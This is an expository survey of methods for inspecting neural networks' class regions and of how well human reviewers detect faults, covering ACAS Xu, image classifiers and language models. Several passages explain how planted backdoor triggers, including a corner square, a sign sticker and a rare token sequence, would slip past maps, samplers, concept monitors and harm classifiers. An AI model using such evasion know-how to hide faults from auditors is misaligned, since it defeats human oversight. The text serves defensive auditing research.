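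A list of rules can have gaps even if every rule is true. In the square example, two rectangles covered all of class 1 except a small triangle. They correspond to the rules "if $x_1 > 1.5$, then class 1" and "if $x_2 > 1.5$, then class 1". A third true rule is "if $x_1 < 1.25$ and $x_2 < 1.25$, then class 2". The three rules are easy to read and never contradict each other, but they leave about 17 per cent of the square undescribed.

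*Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* (Wurm, 2025) studies how hard it is to check such lists. For a ReLU network, checking whether a rule over the inputs holds is co-NP-complete. One counterexample refutes a rule, but no known method can always prove a true rule quickly. Checking whether a list is *exhaustive*, meaning that it determines the output for every input, is also co-NP-hard if the rules can use arbitrary linear conditions. Gopinath and colleagues had already verified extracted rules in 2019, since their input properties are rules of this kind, although Wurm writes that he knows of no earlier attempt.

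Wurm also considers *monotonicity rules*, which compare two inputs. For ACAS Xu, a rule might be that if the advice is "clear of conflict" at one distance, it stays "clear of conflict" at every greater distance when the other four inputs don't change. This rule covers the whole input space. To check it, a verifier can run two copies of the network together and search for a pair of inputs that breaks the rule. The combined network has twice as many inputs and hidden units, so the search may be much slower. If the verifier finds a pair, a reviewer can compare the two encounters and decide whether the network or the rule is wrong.

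## Inspecting class regions when inputs are images or text

The inputs of ACAS Xu are physical quantities that a reviewer understands, but an image classifier's inputs are the brightness values of individual pixels. A reviewer learns nothing from a rule that pixel 412 must lie between 0.2 and 0.7, and a box around an MNIST digit consists of 784 such ranges.

There are also far more cases to look at. If each input can take ten values, there are 100,000 combinations for an ACAS Xu network and $10^{784}$ for a 28-by-28 image. Even with only black and white pixels, there are about $10^{236}$ possible images.

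Most of these images look like television static, but the network still assigns each of them a class. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) suggest in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* that a decision region can extend far beyond anything that resembles the examples of its class, because training only requires the classifier to separate those examples from the examples of other classes. When Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2019) verified a driving network over all possible pixel values in *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks*, the verifier always found counterexamples, but experts rejected them because they looked so unlike real roads.

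A useful inspection must therefore focus on inputs that people can recognise. Researchers have done this by mapping planes through real images, generating inputs that the classifier assigns to a chosen class, and describing inputs with human concepts.

### Planes through real images

Sotoudeh and colleagues chose three drawings of the digit 5 and used SyReNN to compute the exact class map on the triangle between them. Each point in the triangle is a blend

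$$x=a\,x_1+b\,x_2+c\,x_3,\qquad a,b,c\ge 0,\quad a+b+c=1,$$

where $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$ are the three drawings. The colours show exactly where the network stops classifying the blends as 5s and which digits it chooses instead. They repeated this for four networks on the same triangle. One was a convolutional network with 3,604 units, which had 430,502 linear regions there. SyReNN computed its map in about 9 seconds on an ordinary processor and 4 seconds with a graphics processor.

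A blend of two 5s is often not a 5. Suppose one image has a vertical stroke in column 10 and another has the same stroke in column 12. The image halfway between them has two grey strokes, in columns 10 and 12, rather than one stroke in column 11. If the network assigns this blend to a different class, the reviewer must decide what the blend looks like before calling the change a fault. A change of class close to a corner is more worrying, because the blend there still looks almost the same as a real 5.

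Blends make more sense when the corners differ in something that can be averaged. For example, a reviewer could use a clear photograph, a darker copy and a copy with uniform haze. Every point in the triangle would be a plausible picture of the same scene, and the true class would stay the same until the scene became too faint to recognise.

The map is exact for every blend in the triangle but gives no information about other images, so it could easily miss a *backdoor*. A backdoor is a hidden fault, planted during training, that makes the network give a chosen class whenever the input contains a certain trigger, such as a white square in the corner of an image. *Decision Potential Surface* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a paper mainly about language models, describes backdoor attacks as hidden shifts in the decision boundary. In a blend, each pixel's brightness lies between that pixel's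 lowest and highest values in the three original images. If all three images are black in the corner, every blend is black there too, so the map includes no image with the white square.

Drawing more triangles between clean images would not help, for the same reason. There are also far too many to draw, since the 10,000 MNIST test images alone make about 167 billion sets of three. Adding the white square to one corner of the triangle would show how bright it must be to change the class, but only a reviewer who already suspected the square would know to try this.

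### Generating inputs for a chosen class

A search can start from a class and look for an image that receives it. Nguyen and colleagues did this with an evolutionary algorithm, which makes random changes to images and keeps the image with the highest *confidence* so far for each class. Confidence here is a rescaled score. If $s_k$ is the score of class $k$, its confidence is

$$p_k=\frac{e^{s_k}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}},$$

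so the confidences of all the classes add up to 1. With ten classes, a confidence of 99.99 per cent needs a lead of only about 11.4 over nine equal rivals. It measures how far ahead the winning score is, which need not have anything to do with how much the image resembles the class.

The algorithm either changed pixels individually or evolved a small program that computed each pixel's colour from its position. Such programs tend to produce symmetrical and repeated patterns. Nguyen and colleagues tested the algorithm on one network trained on MNIST and another trained on ImageNet, a collection of 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes.

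| Network | How the images were built | Generations | Median confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Separate pixels | 200 | 99.99% |
| MNIST | Patterns | 200 | 99.99% |
| ImageNet | Separate pixels | 20,000 | 21.59% |
| ImageNet | Patterns | 5,000 | 88.11% |

The digit images look nothing like digits. The ImageNet patterns are mostly unrecognisable too, although some contain a feature of their class, such as red stitching on a white background for "baseball". Such features help a reviewer by suggesting what the network responds to. Many patterns repeat the same feature, and removing some of the copies often slightly lowered the network's confidence. Nguyen and colleagues infer that the networks tend to learn small and medium-sized features rather than the overall structure of an object.

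They also tried to remove the problem by adding the fooling images to the training data as an extra class. On MNIST this failed even after 15 rounds, by which point the extra class made up a quarter of the training images. On ImageNet, one round reduced the network's median confidence on new pattern images from 88.1 to 11.7 per cent. That improvement may be narrower than it looks, because the retrained network also put 45 of 70 recognisable pictures made by the same kind of program into the extra class, so it had partly learned to detect the program's style.

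More recent networks have the same weakness. In *Inverting Neural Networks*, Pattichis, Janampa and colleagues (2026) tested two vision transformers (a type of network common in current image models) fine-tuned on MNIST. One, a version of the 2025 model DINOv3, reached 99.8 per cent accuracy. Starting from random images, they used up to 30 steps of a standard equation-solving method to find an image for each digit. Every image they show has a confidence of at least 0.9 for the chosen digit and at most 0.1 for the others. The images look random, and those for DINOv3 more so than those for the smaller, less accurate transformer. Pattichis and colleagues do not report how often the search failed.

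Pattichis and colleagues also have a method that works backwards through simpler networks. It uses the fact that many changes to an image leave the network's output the same, which is one reason class regions are so large. For example, the first layer of the smallest MNIST network that Sotoudeh and colleagues mapped turns 784 pixel values into 100 sums. An image can therefore change in at least 684 independent directions without changing any of those sums or the network's output, until some pixel reaches its limit. The backward method adds random changes of this kind at each layer. Pattichis and colleagues claim that it generates all the images with a given output, but any run produces only a finite sample, and the method sometimes replaces an unstable inverse with an approximation.

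Another option is to train a second network to produce the images. Suhail and Sethi (2025), in *Network Inversion for Generating Confidently Classified Counterfeits*, trained such a generator for classifiers of digits, clothing, house numbers and small colour photographs. They rewarded it for obtaining the requested class with high confidence and penalised it for producing similar images. The classifiers classified the resulting images with near-perfect confidence, although they were clearly different from the training data. Suhail and Sethi also mention a method that turns the network into a logical formula and uses a solver to find inputs that satisfy it. This method produces varied images but is too slow for large networks.

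Anyone can confirm that a generated image belongs to the class region by running the network on it. A search that finds no such image does not prove that none exists. Fooling images are also a weak guide to how the network classifies real inputs, since a road camera, for example, rarely records anything that looks like static. They matter more when an attacker can choose the input, as with a face-recognition lock.

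This kind of search could miss a backdoor even if it targeted the right class. That class's region contains vast numbers of meaningless images, so the algorithm can reach high confidence without producing the trigger. If a white square did appear in the noise, the reviewer would have no reason to notice it.

### Sampling realistic inputs

*Bayes-TrEx* avoids most of the static by taking into account how likely an image is to occur. Booth, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Bayes-TrEx*, start with a generator of realistic images and a target confidence $t$ for class $k$. They then sample images with weights proportional to

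$$p(x)\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{(f_k(x)-t)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),$$

where $p(x)$ is the probability of the image under the generator, $f_k(x)$ is the classifier's confidence in class $k$, and $\sigma$ is 0.05. An image whose confidence is 0.1 away from the target keeps about 14 per cent of its original weight, and one that is 0.5 away keeps practically none.

This method can find confident mistakes without labelled examples of them. The user removes a class from the generator and asks for images that the classifier confidently assigns to that class. One experiment used CLEVR, a collection of computer-drawn scenes with cubes, spheres and cylinders. The sampler found a scene with no spheres that the classifier was 97.1 per cent confident contained exactly one sphere. A heat map of the pixels that mattered most highlighted a small red cylinder. When Booth and colleagues removed the cylinder, the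 confidence dropped to 0.1 per cent. A reviewer can understand a fault like this at once, but could learn very little from a polytope in pixel space.

The test sets were less informative than the sampler. Booth and colleagues found between 0 and 15 confident mistakes for each target they examined among 15,000 CLEVR test images. They found none for "two cylinders", but the sampler generated some. The 10,000 MNIST test images included 84 apparent confident mistakes, but 60 of these were correct answers to mislabelled images.

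A classifier with higher overall accuracy can also be wrong more often when it is confident. Booth and colleagues compared two classifiers trained on photographs of house numbers and tested on MNIST digits. One had also adapted to MNIST using unlabelled images, and its accuracy was 71 per cent, compared with 61 per cent for the other. The researchers then generated digits that each classifier labelled with high confidence and checked ten per class by hand. The adapted classifier was right on only 72 per cent of these images, compared with 80 per cent for the other. The samples are small, but they suggest that the adapted classifier is less reliable when it is highly confident.

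A sampler may find nothing because no matching images exist or because it is poor at finding them. Booth and colleagues had this problem when they looked for sharp, realistic digits that were ambiguous to the classifier. They trained a new classifier to be ambiguous and ran the sampler again with the same generator. The sampler then succeeded for all ten pairs of digits they tried, so it had probably failed earlier because the original classifier was rarely ambiguous on sharp images. Before trusting a search that finds nothing, a reviewer could run the same kind of check by planting a known fault in a copy of the network and seeing whether the search finds it.

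Each search is fairly slow, with the 500 samples for one CLEVR target taking about half an hour at 3.75 seconds per sample. Booth and colleagues chose the number of samples by rule of thumb, because there is no general way to tell when this kind of sampling has covered everything. They warn that finding no bad samples does not show that a system has no defects.

The preference for likely images makes rare triggers especially hard to find. Suppose ordinary confident mistakes make up one in a thousand of the generator's images, and images with the trigger make up one in a billion. Only about one in a million of the sampled mistakes would then contain the trigger. Even if the samples were independent, a run of 2,000 would have only about a 0.2 per cent chance of including an image with the trigger. A generator trained only on clean images might never produce the trigger.

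### Concept detectors

Cheng and colleagues found a way to use a reviewer's description of a road image, such as "the road bends to the right", in a proof. They studied a network developed by Audi that takes a camera image and outputs the next point for the car to steer towards and the direction it should face. They asked people to label images by whether the road bends sharply to the right, then trained a small detector to predict these labels from the values of hidden units close to the network's output instead of from the pixels.

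A verifier can then ask whether any set of values $v$ in that layer satisfies both

$$\text{detector}(v)=\text{“bends right”}\quad\text{and}\quad \text{steering}(v)=\text{“far left”}.$$

This requires analysing only the detector and the last few layers, which makes the proof feasible for a very large network. The values have to be limited, because many combinations would never occur on a real road. Cheng and colleagues limited them to the ranges observed on the training images, which came from one section of a German motorway. In some cases they also limited the differences between neighbouring units. In the car, a monitor has to check that the values stay within these limits and raise a warning if they do not.

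With these conditions, they proved that the network never suggests steering far to the left when the road bends right. They could not prove that it never suggests going straight on, and they suspected the network itself was the reason. Some detectors did not work. The one for traffic in the adjacent lane was barely better than chance. The late layers of a steering network probably discard most information that steering doesn't need, so a detector there can't recover it.

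The proof is only as reliable as the detector. Cheng and colleagues write $\gamma$ for the probability that an image shows a bend and the detector misses it, and give the safety claim a statistical guarantee of $1-\gamma$, provided all the training images are safe. This guarantee has the same weakness as the one Jin and colleagues attach to their rules. If only 0.1 per cent of images show a sharp bend, a detector that never reports one still gets a guarantee of 99.9 per cent. The share of bends that the detector misses would be more informative.

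A backdoor could also fool the detector and the network together. Suppose a sticker on a road sign makes the late layers take the same values on a right-hand bend as they normally do on a left-hand one. The detector reads those values, so it reports no right-hand bend, and the monitor raises no alarm because the values are normal. The car steers left, and the proof is still correct as stated. A detector that read the pixels separately might catch this, but the verifier would then have to analyse the whole network again.

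### Grouping errors automatically

Concepts can also help a reviewer who has a long list of mistakes. A program can group misclassified inputs with similar hidden-unit values, and a person or another model can then name what each group has in common. Similarly, the Prophecy rule in the last section matched 54 misread digits, but it described them by conditions on hidden units instead of a name. Booth and colleagues leave clustering the examples that their sampler generates to future work.

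A name for a group of misclassified inputs can be accurate and still misleading, so the reviewer needs to compare the error rate for inputs that fit the name with the rate for those that don't. Suppose that a classifier misreads 50 of 10,000 images and that 40 of the 50 are dark. If 8,000 of the 10,000 images are dark, the error rate is 0.5 per cent for dark and bright images alike, and naming the errors "dark images" would wrongly suggest that the classifier does worse on dark images.

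Grouping offers no guarantee about errors outside the list. It also needs either correct labels or a person to say which answers are wrong. If no input in the data contains the trigger, the trigger causes no errors there, so no group forms. If only two or three inputs contain it, a program that looks for large groups may discard them as noise.

### When the inputs are text

A language model receives text as a sequence of *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list, so no sentence lies halfway between "turn left" and "turn right". The model converts each token into a list of numbers, and a program could average these lists, but the result would not normally correspond to any text a user could type. Language models also multiply together and exponentiate values that depend on the input, so they are not piecewise-linear and the exact methods from earlier sections do not apply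 directly.

One advantage of discrete inputs is that a small neighbourhood contains finitely many texts. One Qwen-3 model that Liang and colleagues mention has a vocabulary of 151,936 tokens, so a ten-token prompt has about 1.5 million neighbours that differ in one token. Someone with enough computing power could test them all, but about a trillion prompts differ in two tokens, and there are about $10^{52}$ ten-token prompts altogether. Local robustness is also often the wrong requirement for text, because a small change such as adding "not" can reverse the meaning of a sentence.

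In *Probing the Decision Boundaries of In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, Zhao, Nguyen and Grover (2024) mapped which inputs language models assign to each class in a simple task. Each prompt gave up to 256 examples of number pairs, each labelled "Foo" or "Bar", followed by a new pair for the model to label. For the models whose scores they could read, they took the label with the higher score. They tested each model on 2,500 pairs in a 50 by 50 grid and coloured each point by the label the model gave it.

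In one task, a straight line could separate the two classes, and a standard classifier drew a smooth boundary. The language models, including GPT-4o, instead produced fragmented regions, with islands of one label inside the other. More examples in the prompt raised accuracy but did not remove the islands, while training a model on 1,000 similar tasks made the regions smoother. The boundary also moved when Zhao and colleagues shuffled the examples, renamed the labels or stored the model's weights with less precision, so a map describes a model together with one particular prompt.

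These models are now old, and newer ones may behave differently, but the method is still useful and could sometimes give a complete map. The sample prompt in the paper uses whole numbers below 100. If every input had that form, there would be only 10,000 possible pairs, and four times as many queries would cover them all. The map would still not show how a model responds to prompts with other examples or extra words.

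Zhao and colleagues also report fragmented regions for six real text tasks, including detecting hate speech and sorting news by topic. This evidence is weaker because they reduced each text to two coordinates and gave the model those instead of the text. The maps therefore show how the model classifies pairs of numbers, which may be quite different from how it classifies the texts.

*LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) finds that models are unreliable when asked what change to an input would alter their answer, although asking would be a much easier way to locate the boundary. The changes they suggest usually alter the answer but tend to be much larger than necessary, so they reveal little about where the boundary lies. There is a trade-off between altering the answer and keeping the change small. Prompting the models to predict their own behaviour first did not significantly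 improve the results. A reviewer should therefore test any suggested change by running the model on it.

### Models that write free text

When a language model writes a reply, each possible reply can count as a class. Liang and colleagues calculate that a Qwen-3 model with replies of up to 32,768 tokens would have about $10^{169{,}790}$ decision regions. They propose to measure how close a prompt is to a boundary without listing the regions. If $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the two most likely replies to prompt $x$, they define

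$$\Phi(x)=\bigl(\log P(y_1\mid x)-\log P(y_2\mid x)\bigr)^2 ,$$

which is zero exactly when the two replies tie. Since nobody can find the two most likely replies by checking them all, they sample $K$ replies and use the two most likely ones in the sample.

Liang and colleagues prove bounds on the error, but the bounds depend on whether the sample contains the most likely reply. If that reply has probability 0.001, a sample of 2,500 misses it about 8 per cent of the time. A long reply can have a far smaller probability, which they acknowledge is an inherent difficulty. In their tests, 10,000 samples kept the error in $\Phi$ below 64 with 90 per cent confidence, judged against an estimate from 20,000 samples. Because $\Phi$ is a square, an error of 64 could make a tie look like a gap of 8, as if one reply were about 3,000 times as likely as the other.

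Liang and colleagues applied the method to models before and after alignment training, using a collection of harmful requests. The surface became flatter and smoother after training, which they interpret as broad areas that favour refusal. But a low value of $\Phi$ only means that the top two replies are about equally likely, and these could be two wordings of the same refusal, or a refusal and dangerous instructions.

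A reviewer who cares about that difference can pass each reply to another classifier, which assigns it to a short list of classes such as "refusal", "harmless answer" and "harmful answer". Different wordings of the same refusal then fall into one class. Since a model often chooses its reply at random, each prompt has a probability for each class:

$$q_k(x)=\sum_{y\,:\,h(y)=k}P(y\mid x),$$

where $h(y)$ is the class that the second classifier assigns to reply $y$. A program can estimate $q_k$ by sampling replies, and then search for prompts with a high probability of "harmful answer". As with random points on a slice, though, a small sample can easily miss a rare harmful reply.

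The resulting map combines the errors of both models. Suppose one reply in 10,000 is harmful, and the second classifier catches 99 per cent of harmful replies and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the others. Among a million replies, it flags 99 harmful ones and 9,999 harmless ones, so less than 1 per cent of the flagged replies are harmful. The reviewer also can't tell from the map which model made a mistake, so she has to read the replies.

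A trigger can be extremely rare among text inputs. Qwen-3's vocabulary allows about $8\times10^{25}$ sequences of five tokens. If a backdoor responds to only one of them, a billion random attempts would almost certainly miss it, and nobody would normally type it by accident.

The short list of classes also brings back part of the problem of writing a specification in advance. A program with a hidden security flaw would count as a "harmless answer" unless someone had trained the second classifier to detect such flaws. The map would show sound and sabotaged programs in the same colour. A reviewer can recover some of what the labels leave out by reading a sample of replies from every class, including the harmless one.

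## How well people recognise faults when they are shown a model's behaviour

A reviewer who reads a sample of replies or looks through a set of maps may still not recognise a bad decision when she sees one. Two computer scientists flagged the three suspicious features on the ACAS Xu map, but nobody knows how many others they missed, or how much sound advice another reviewer would have wrongly flagged. To find out, researchers need experiments in which they already know where the faults are.

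### From a fault to a flag

To find a fault, a reviewer has to look at the part of the input space that contains it, notice the model's decision there, and realise that the decision is wrong. The last two steps are easy to confuse. *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding* (2022) distinguishes the model's decision boundary, where the predicted class changes, from the task's decision boundary, where the class should change. The model's errors lie between the two. A class map shows only the model's boundary, so the reviewer has to use her own knowledge to judge where the task's boundary lies.

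Suppose the behaviour a person examines has probability $s$ of containing a given fault. If the fault is there, she notices it with probability $n$, and if she notices it, she judges it to be wrong with probability $j$. She therefore finds the fault with probability $s\,n\,j$. If $s = 0.5$ and $n = j = 0.9$, which are invented values, she finds about 80 per cent of the faults she is shown but only about 40 per cent of all the faults in the network.

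She will also flag some behaviour that is fine. Suppose she inspects 100 slices, 2 of which hold a fault, and she catches 80 per cent of the faults and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the sound slices. On average, she correctly flags 1.6 faulty slices and wrongly flags 4.9 sound ones. The table varies one number at a time, and all the figures are invented.

| Case | True flags | False flags | Share of flags that are true |
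|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 1.6 | 4.9 | 25% |
| She catches every fault | 2.0 | 4.9 | 29% |
| She wrongly flags only 1% of sound slices | 1.6 | 1.0 | 62% |
| Faults are ten times rarer | 0.16 | 5.0 | 3% |

Cutting false alarms improves an auditor's list of flags much more than detecting every fault would. Auditors therefore need to know both the detection rate and the false-alarm rate, but many studies report only one of them.

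### What researchers have tested on maps

No published study appears to have measured how well people find unknown faults on a class map or in a computed preimage. The closest large experiment is probably *Intuitiveness in Active Teaching* (2020), which recruited 800 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk. Participants saw a two-dimensional picture of the true classes with a classifier's boundaries drawn on top, and clicked on points to add to its training data. The experiment compared two kinds of classifier, each with and without the earlier points shown. Participants could see every error by comparing the classifier's regions with the true ones, so they didn't need to know the right class themselves.

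In *Human-in-the-loop*, Benato, Grosu and colleagues (2024) showed people a classifier's decision boundaries while they labelled data by hand. Combining this with automatic labelling significantly improved the classifier for little effort. This is a practical use of class maps, but the people were not looking for dangerous decisions.

The newest research mostly evaluates the maps themselves rather than how well people read them. *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds* (2025), for example, evaluates its computed regions by their purity and coverage. Such measures bear on whether a fault appears in the picture at all, and recent findings on this question are discouraging for *decision maps*. A decision map flattens a dataset into two dimensions. A program then converts each position in the picture back into a full input, a step called inverse projection,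 and colours the position by the class that the classifier assigns to that input.

Wang (2025), in *Enhanced Decision Maps for Exploring Classification Models*, found that existing methods for drawing decision maps cover only a small part of a high-dimensional data space. The inputs they show lie on something like a surface running through that space, so the maps don't show faults elsewhere. Wang also reports that in one case decision maps helped geologists interpret a classifier of mineral deposits, which is encouraging but wasn't a controlled test.

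Decision maps can also cause false alarms. *ShapDBM* (2026) introduces a way of drawing them that raised the share of data points in the correct zone from 25.3 to 85.4 per cent for a classifier of house numbers. The improved map still has small islands near one class, which the paper treats as artefacts. An island on an exact slice is a real pocket of decisions, so a reviewer who has learned to flag islands there could easily flag these artefacts too.

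*LCIP* (2026), a paper on inverse projection, tested fifteen participants, from undergraduates to postdoctoral researchers in visualisation. They saw 20 images, half of them real and half generated from positions on a map. They correctly classified 39.67 per cent as real or generated, significantly below the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Images this convincing make it easier for a reviewer to say what the right class would be, but she can no longer rely on appearance to dismiss inputs that would never occur.

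The remaining evidence is indirect because it comes from people who looked at explanations, rules, groups of errors or generated images rather than class maps. Some of their difficulties would probably also arise with class maps.

### Known and unknown faults

People search differently when they know what they are looking for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* with 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. The participants assessed dog-breed classifiers, some of which relied on a *spurious signal*, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has nothing to do with the task. The researchers warned only a randomly chosen group that there might be spurious signals.

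Participants in the control condition saw only the model's predictions, and the others also saw one of three kinds of explanation. SmoothGrad highlights the pixels that influenced a prediction, TCAV measures how strongly a prediction depends on a concept the user has named, and influence ranking lists the most influential training images. Everyone rated how likely they were to recommend the model for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The table gives the median ratings.

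| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence ranking | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Only the TCAV group clearly rejected the faulty model, and only when given a warning. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that these explanations are unreliable for finding a signal the user does not already suspect.

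The medians suggest a slightly different reading, because in the TCAV groups the warning lowered the ratings of both the faulty and the sound model by one point. The gap between them stayed the same, so the warning may have made people more suspicious in general without helping them tell the models apart. The SmoothGrad and TCAV groups also rated the models one point apart without any warning, while the control group rated both 4. The explanations may have helped a little, but medians on a five-point scale are too coarse to settle the matter.

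Explanations can raise false alarms, and a reviewer who trusts them might reject a sound model. Adebayo and colleagues added a hospital tag to hand X-rays and ran a sound model that ignored such tags. Methods that highlight pixels still tended to highlight the tag. On a similarity measure where two random images typically score much less than 0.1, their output scored 0.46 to 0.61 when compared with the explanation expected from a model that relied on the tag.

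Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) ran a larger test in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*. They planted 12 faults, known as backdoors, in an image classifier. One made it tend to answer "cicada" whenever a fork appeared, and another made it answer "bullfrog" when an image contained a smiley-face patch. They then used nine tools to generate images that might reveal each trigger, and asked 1,000 people to identify the triggers. Each participant saw the images from one tool, or from all nine together, and picked the trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5 per cent of the time.

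No single tool helped people find the right answer more than half the time on average. The best ones produced patches that fooled the network, either with an image generator or by searching through natural photographs. People did best with all nine tools together, but the difference was not statistically significant. None of the tools worked for backdoors triggered by the style of a whole image, such as an image redrawn with the texture of jelly beans.

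Real auditing would be harder than this test, in which the participants knew that there was a trigger and had the correct answer on a list. An auditor who sees a blurry fork among other odd shapes has no list of possible answers. Casper and colleagues add that networks learn planted backdoors unusually strongly, so ordinary faults may show up less clearly.

Recent studies with participants tend to skip the step of noticing a fault. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) describes a randomised trial in which 70 people without AI expertise tried to identify why an agent had failed, 37 with explanations and 33 without. This tests diagnosis, which begins after somebody has noticed the failure. *VITAL* (2025), which generates images of what a network responds to, had participants rate on a five-point scale how well the images matched sets of reference images. A good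 match may help an auditor, but the task contained no fault to find. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) describes detecting spurious correlations as a significant challenge for interpretability methods, so newer tools have not yet made the older results obsolete.

### Approving a bad rule

A reviewer who sees a fault may not object to it. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, gave 62 people formal rules for a team of robots playing capture the flag on a grid. The rules were written in signal temporal logic, a notation for stating what must happen and when. For each rule, participants had to decide whether every plan that obeyed it would win the game. They could answer that the rule was valid, that no plan could satisfy it, or that it allowed a losing plan. Each person judged 30 cases and earned more for correct answers.

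On average, participants got 45 per cent right, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Half of the rules were valid, so someone who answered "valid" every time would have scored about 50 per cent.

People more often made the dangerous mistake, which was to accept a rule that allowed the team to lose. They misjudged such rules more often than not, but were mostly right about valid rules. Siu and colleagues suspect that many participants stopped checking once they found one winning plan. When they reanalysed data from an earlier study, they found that students and researchers who knew a related logic also had more trouble rejecting a bad match than accepting a good one.

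A reviewer of class regions could make the same mistake. The ACAS Xu rule that gives "strong left" for a close intruder on the right covers a wide range of angles. She might picture one encounter in which a left turn makes sense and approve the rule without considering the rest of the range. A map reduces this risk by showing the whole range at once, but only for the inputs that vary on that slice.

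Simpler wording may help less than expected. The participants saw the rules as formulas, indented English text or decision trees. They preferred the text, but the format made no significant difference to their accuracy. Siu and colleagues also looked at 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that claimed their formal rules were easy for people to interpret, and found that none had tested the claim on anyone besides the authors.

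### Describing a fault wrongly

A reviewer can also spot real errors and draw the wrong conclusion from them. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, studied this with 15 computer-science students who had experience of machine learning. The model detected everyday objects in photographs. Each student saw 12 groups of 20 photographs. All the photographs in a group contained a certain object, and those in which the model had missed it had red borders. For each group, the student described a kind of photograph on which they thought the model did badly, such as "broccoli on pizza".

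Two programs, Domino and PlaneSpot, had sorted errors into groups with something in common. The comparison groups were random samples of errors. Johnson and colleagues then collected other photographs that fitted each description and ran the model on them. They counted a description as correct if the model's accuracy on those photographs was at least 20 percentage points lower than for the object in general. They found enough photographs to check 136 of the 180 descriptions.

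| Source of the group | Correct descriptions |
|---|---|
| Random errors | 35% |
| PlaneSpot | 49% |
| Domino | 73% |

Only Domino's advantage over random errors was statistically significant. The red borders marked the errors, so participants did not have to notice them, but they still described the fault wrongly about half the time.

Descriptions that fitted their group of photographs well were no more likely to be right. Of those that matched at least 15 of the 20 photographs, 60 per cent were correct, compared with 61 per cent of all descriptions based on Domino and PlaneSpot. These programs look for errors, so they may pick the few failures from a kind of photograph that the model usually gets right. Three students described each group. For the groups from the two programs, all three students gave the same description only a quarter of the time, and they gave three different descriptions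 30 per cent of the time.

Someone who finds a pocket on one slice of a class map may also generalise too far from it. "The network turns left whenever the intruder is behind" might describe every point in the pocket and still be false at other speeds. Running the network on other inputs that fit the description is an easy way to test it.

### Expert and lay reviewers

Studies have mostly tested whether people know how to read a display, which is a different kind of expertise from knowing what a system should do. In Siu and colleagues' study, familiarity with formal methods correlated only weakly with better scores (rank correlation 0.279). The 13 participants most familiar with formal methods were very confident, and equally so whether they were right or wrong. The others were slightly less confident in their wrong answers.

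In *MultiCaM-Vis* (2023), 12 graduate students used charts to find correct and incorrect classifications. Those with a background in machine learning were 94 per cent accurate and the others about 86 per cent. The groups had only seven and five people, so the difference may not mean much, but both groups could read the charts. Their tasks had definite answers in the charts, unlike noticing that a decision is unsafe.

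Professionals can also misread what they are shown. MIT Technology Review describes an experiment with 11 AI professionals at Microsoft, who used interpretability tools on a model trained on census data. The tools sometimes helped them spot missing values, but they tended to trust the visualisations too much, and some could not say what they were looking at.

Knowledge of the application is probably more important for judging a class map. *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (2025) points out that unusual behaviour in a medical model can be clinically valid but rare, so a domain expert often has to decide whether it is a fault. Johnson and colleagues avoided this issue by using objects that a small child could recognise. A useful study of ACAS Xu would compare how well pilots, the system's designers and computer scientists judge the same maps, some with planted faults and some without. Until someone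 measures detection rates this way, the case for domain experts rests on common sense, which seems strong here.

### Aids for reviewers

Ranking the regions would let a reviewer start with the most suspicious ones. The best evidence for some kind of sorting is Domino's 73 per cent, but Domino needs labelled data to identify wrong answers. Without labels, a program could rank regions by size or by how likely their inputs are. No study with participants seems to have tested either ranking on class regions. Ranking by size would put small regions last, and ranking by likelihood would put rare triggers last. Ranking by unusualness would find some of these, but it would also pick out rare behaviour that is valid.

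Comparing two models also narrows the search, because if only one class is acceptable, at least one model must be wrong wherever they disagree. The reviewer would miss any fault that both share. There is little evidence that people benefit. *MLMC* (2025), a tool for comparing several classifiers, was tested informally with six users. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) compares explanations from models with and without a spurious signal, and argues that some explanations may be effective for detecting unknown signals after all. However, it measures the information in the explanations, which a person may not be able to use. An auditor also rarely has a model known to be sound to compare against.

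The way a program draws data can greatly affect how accurately people classify it. In *Learning Representations by Humans, for Humans* (2019), a program repeatedly adjusted a two-dimensional picture of some data according to how well people classified points from it. Their average accuracy rose from 68 to 91 per cent over five rounds. The program could improve the picture only because it had the correct answers. Designers don't have these for unknown faults, so they would have to tune their maps on faults they had planted, and the improvement might not carry over.

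Giving people more explanation does not reliably help them. *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024) reviewed 68 user studies of saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that influenced a classifier. Some studies found benefits, but findings of no effect were more common, and some found that people did worse. The maps led people to assume the classifier was right and to agree with it even when it was wrong. A tidy picture of a class region could mislead an auditor in the same way.

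A second human reviewer is a simple alternative. If the two reviewers make mistakes independently, then at the invented rates used earlier, acting only on slices that both flag leaves 1.3 true flags and 0.2 false ones. Acting on slices that either flags gives 1.9 true and 9.6 false. But their mistakes are unlikely to be independent. A shared tendency to approve would make both miss the same faults, and given the disagreements that Johnson and colleagues found, requiring agreement could discard good flags. They suggest having reviewers discuss their differences and giving them examples that contradict their first idea. Siu and colleagues propose asking people which of several rules is valid, showing example runs alongside each rule, and training people as auditors. These suggestions are sensible, but neither study tested them.

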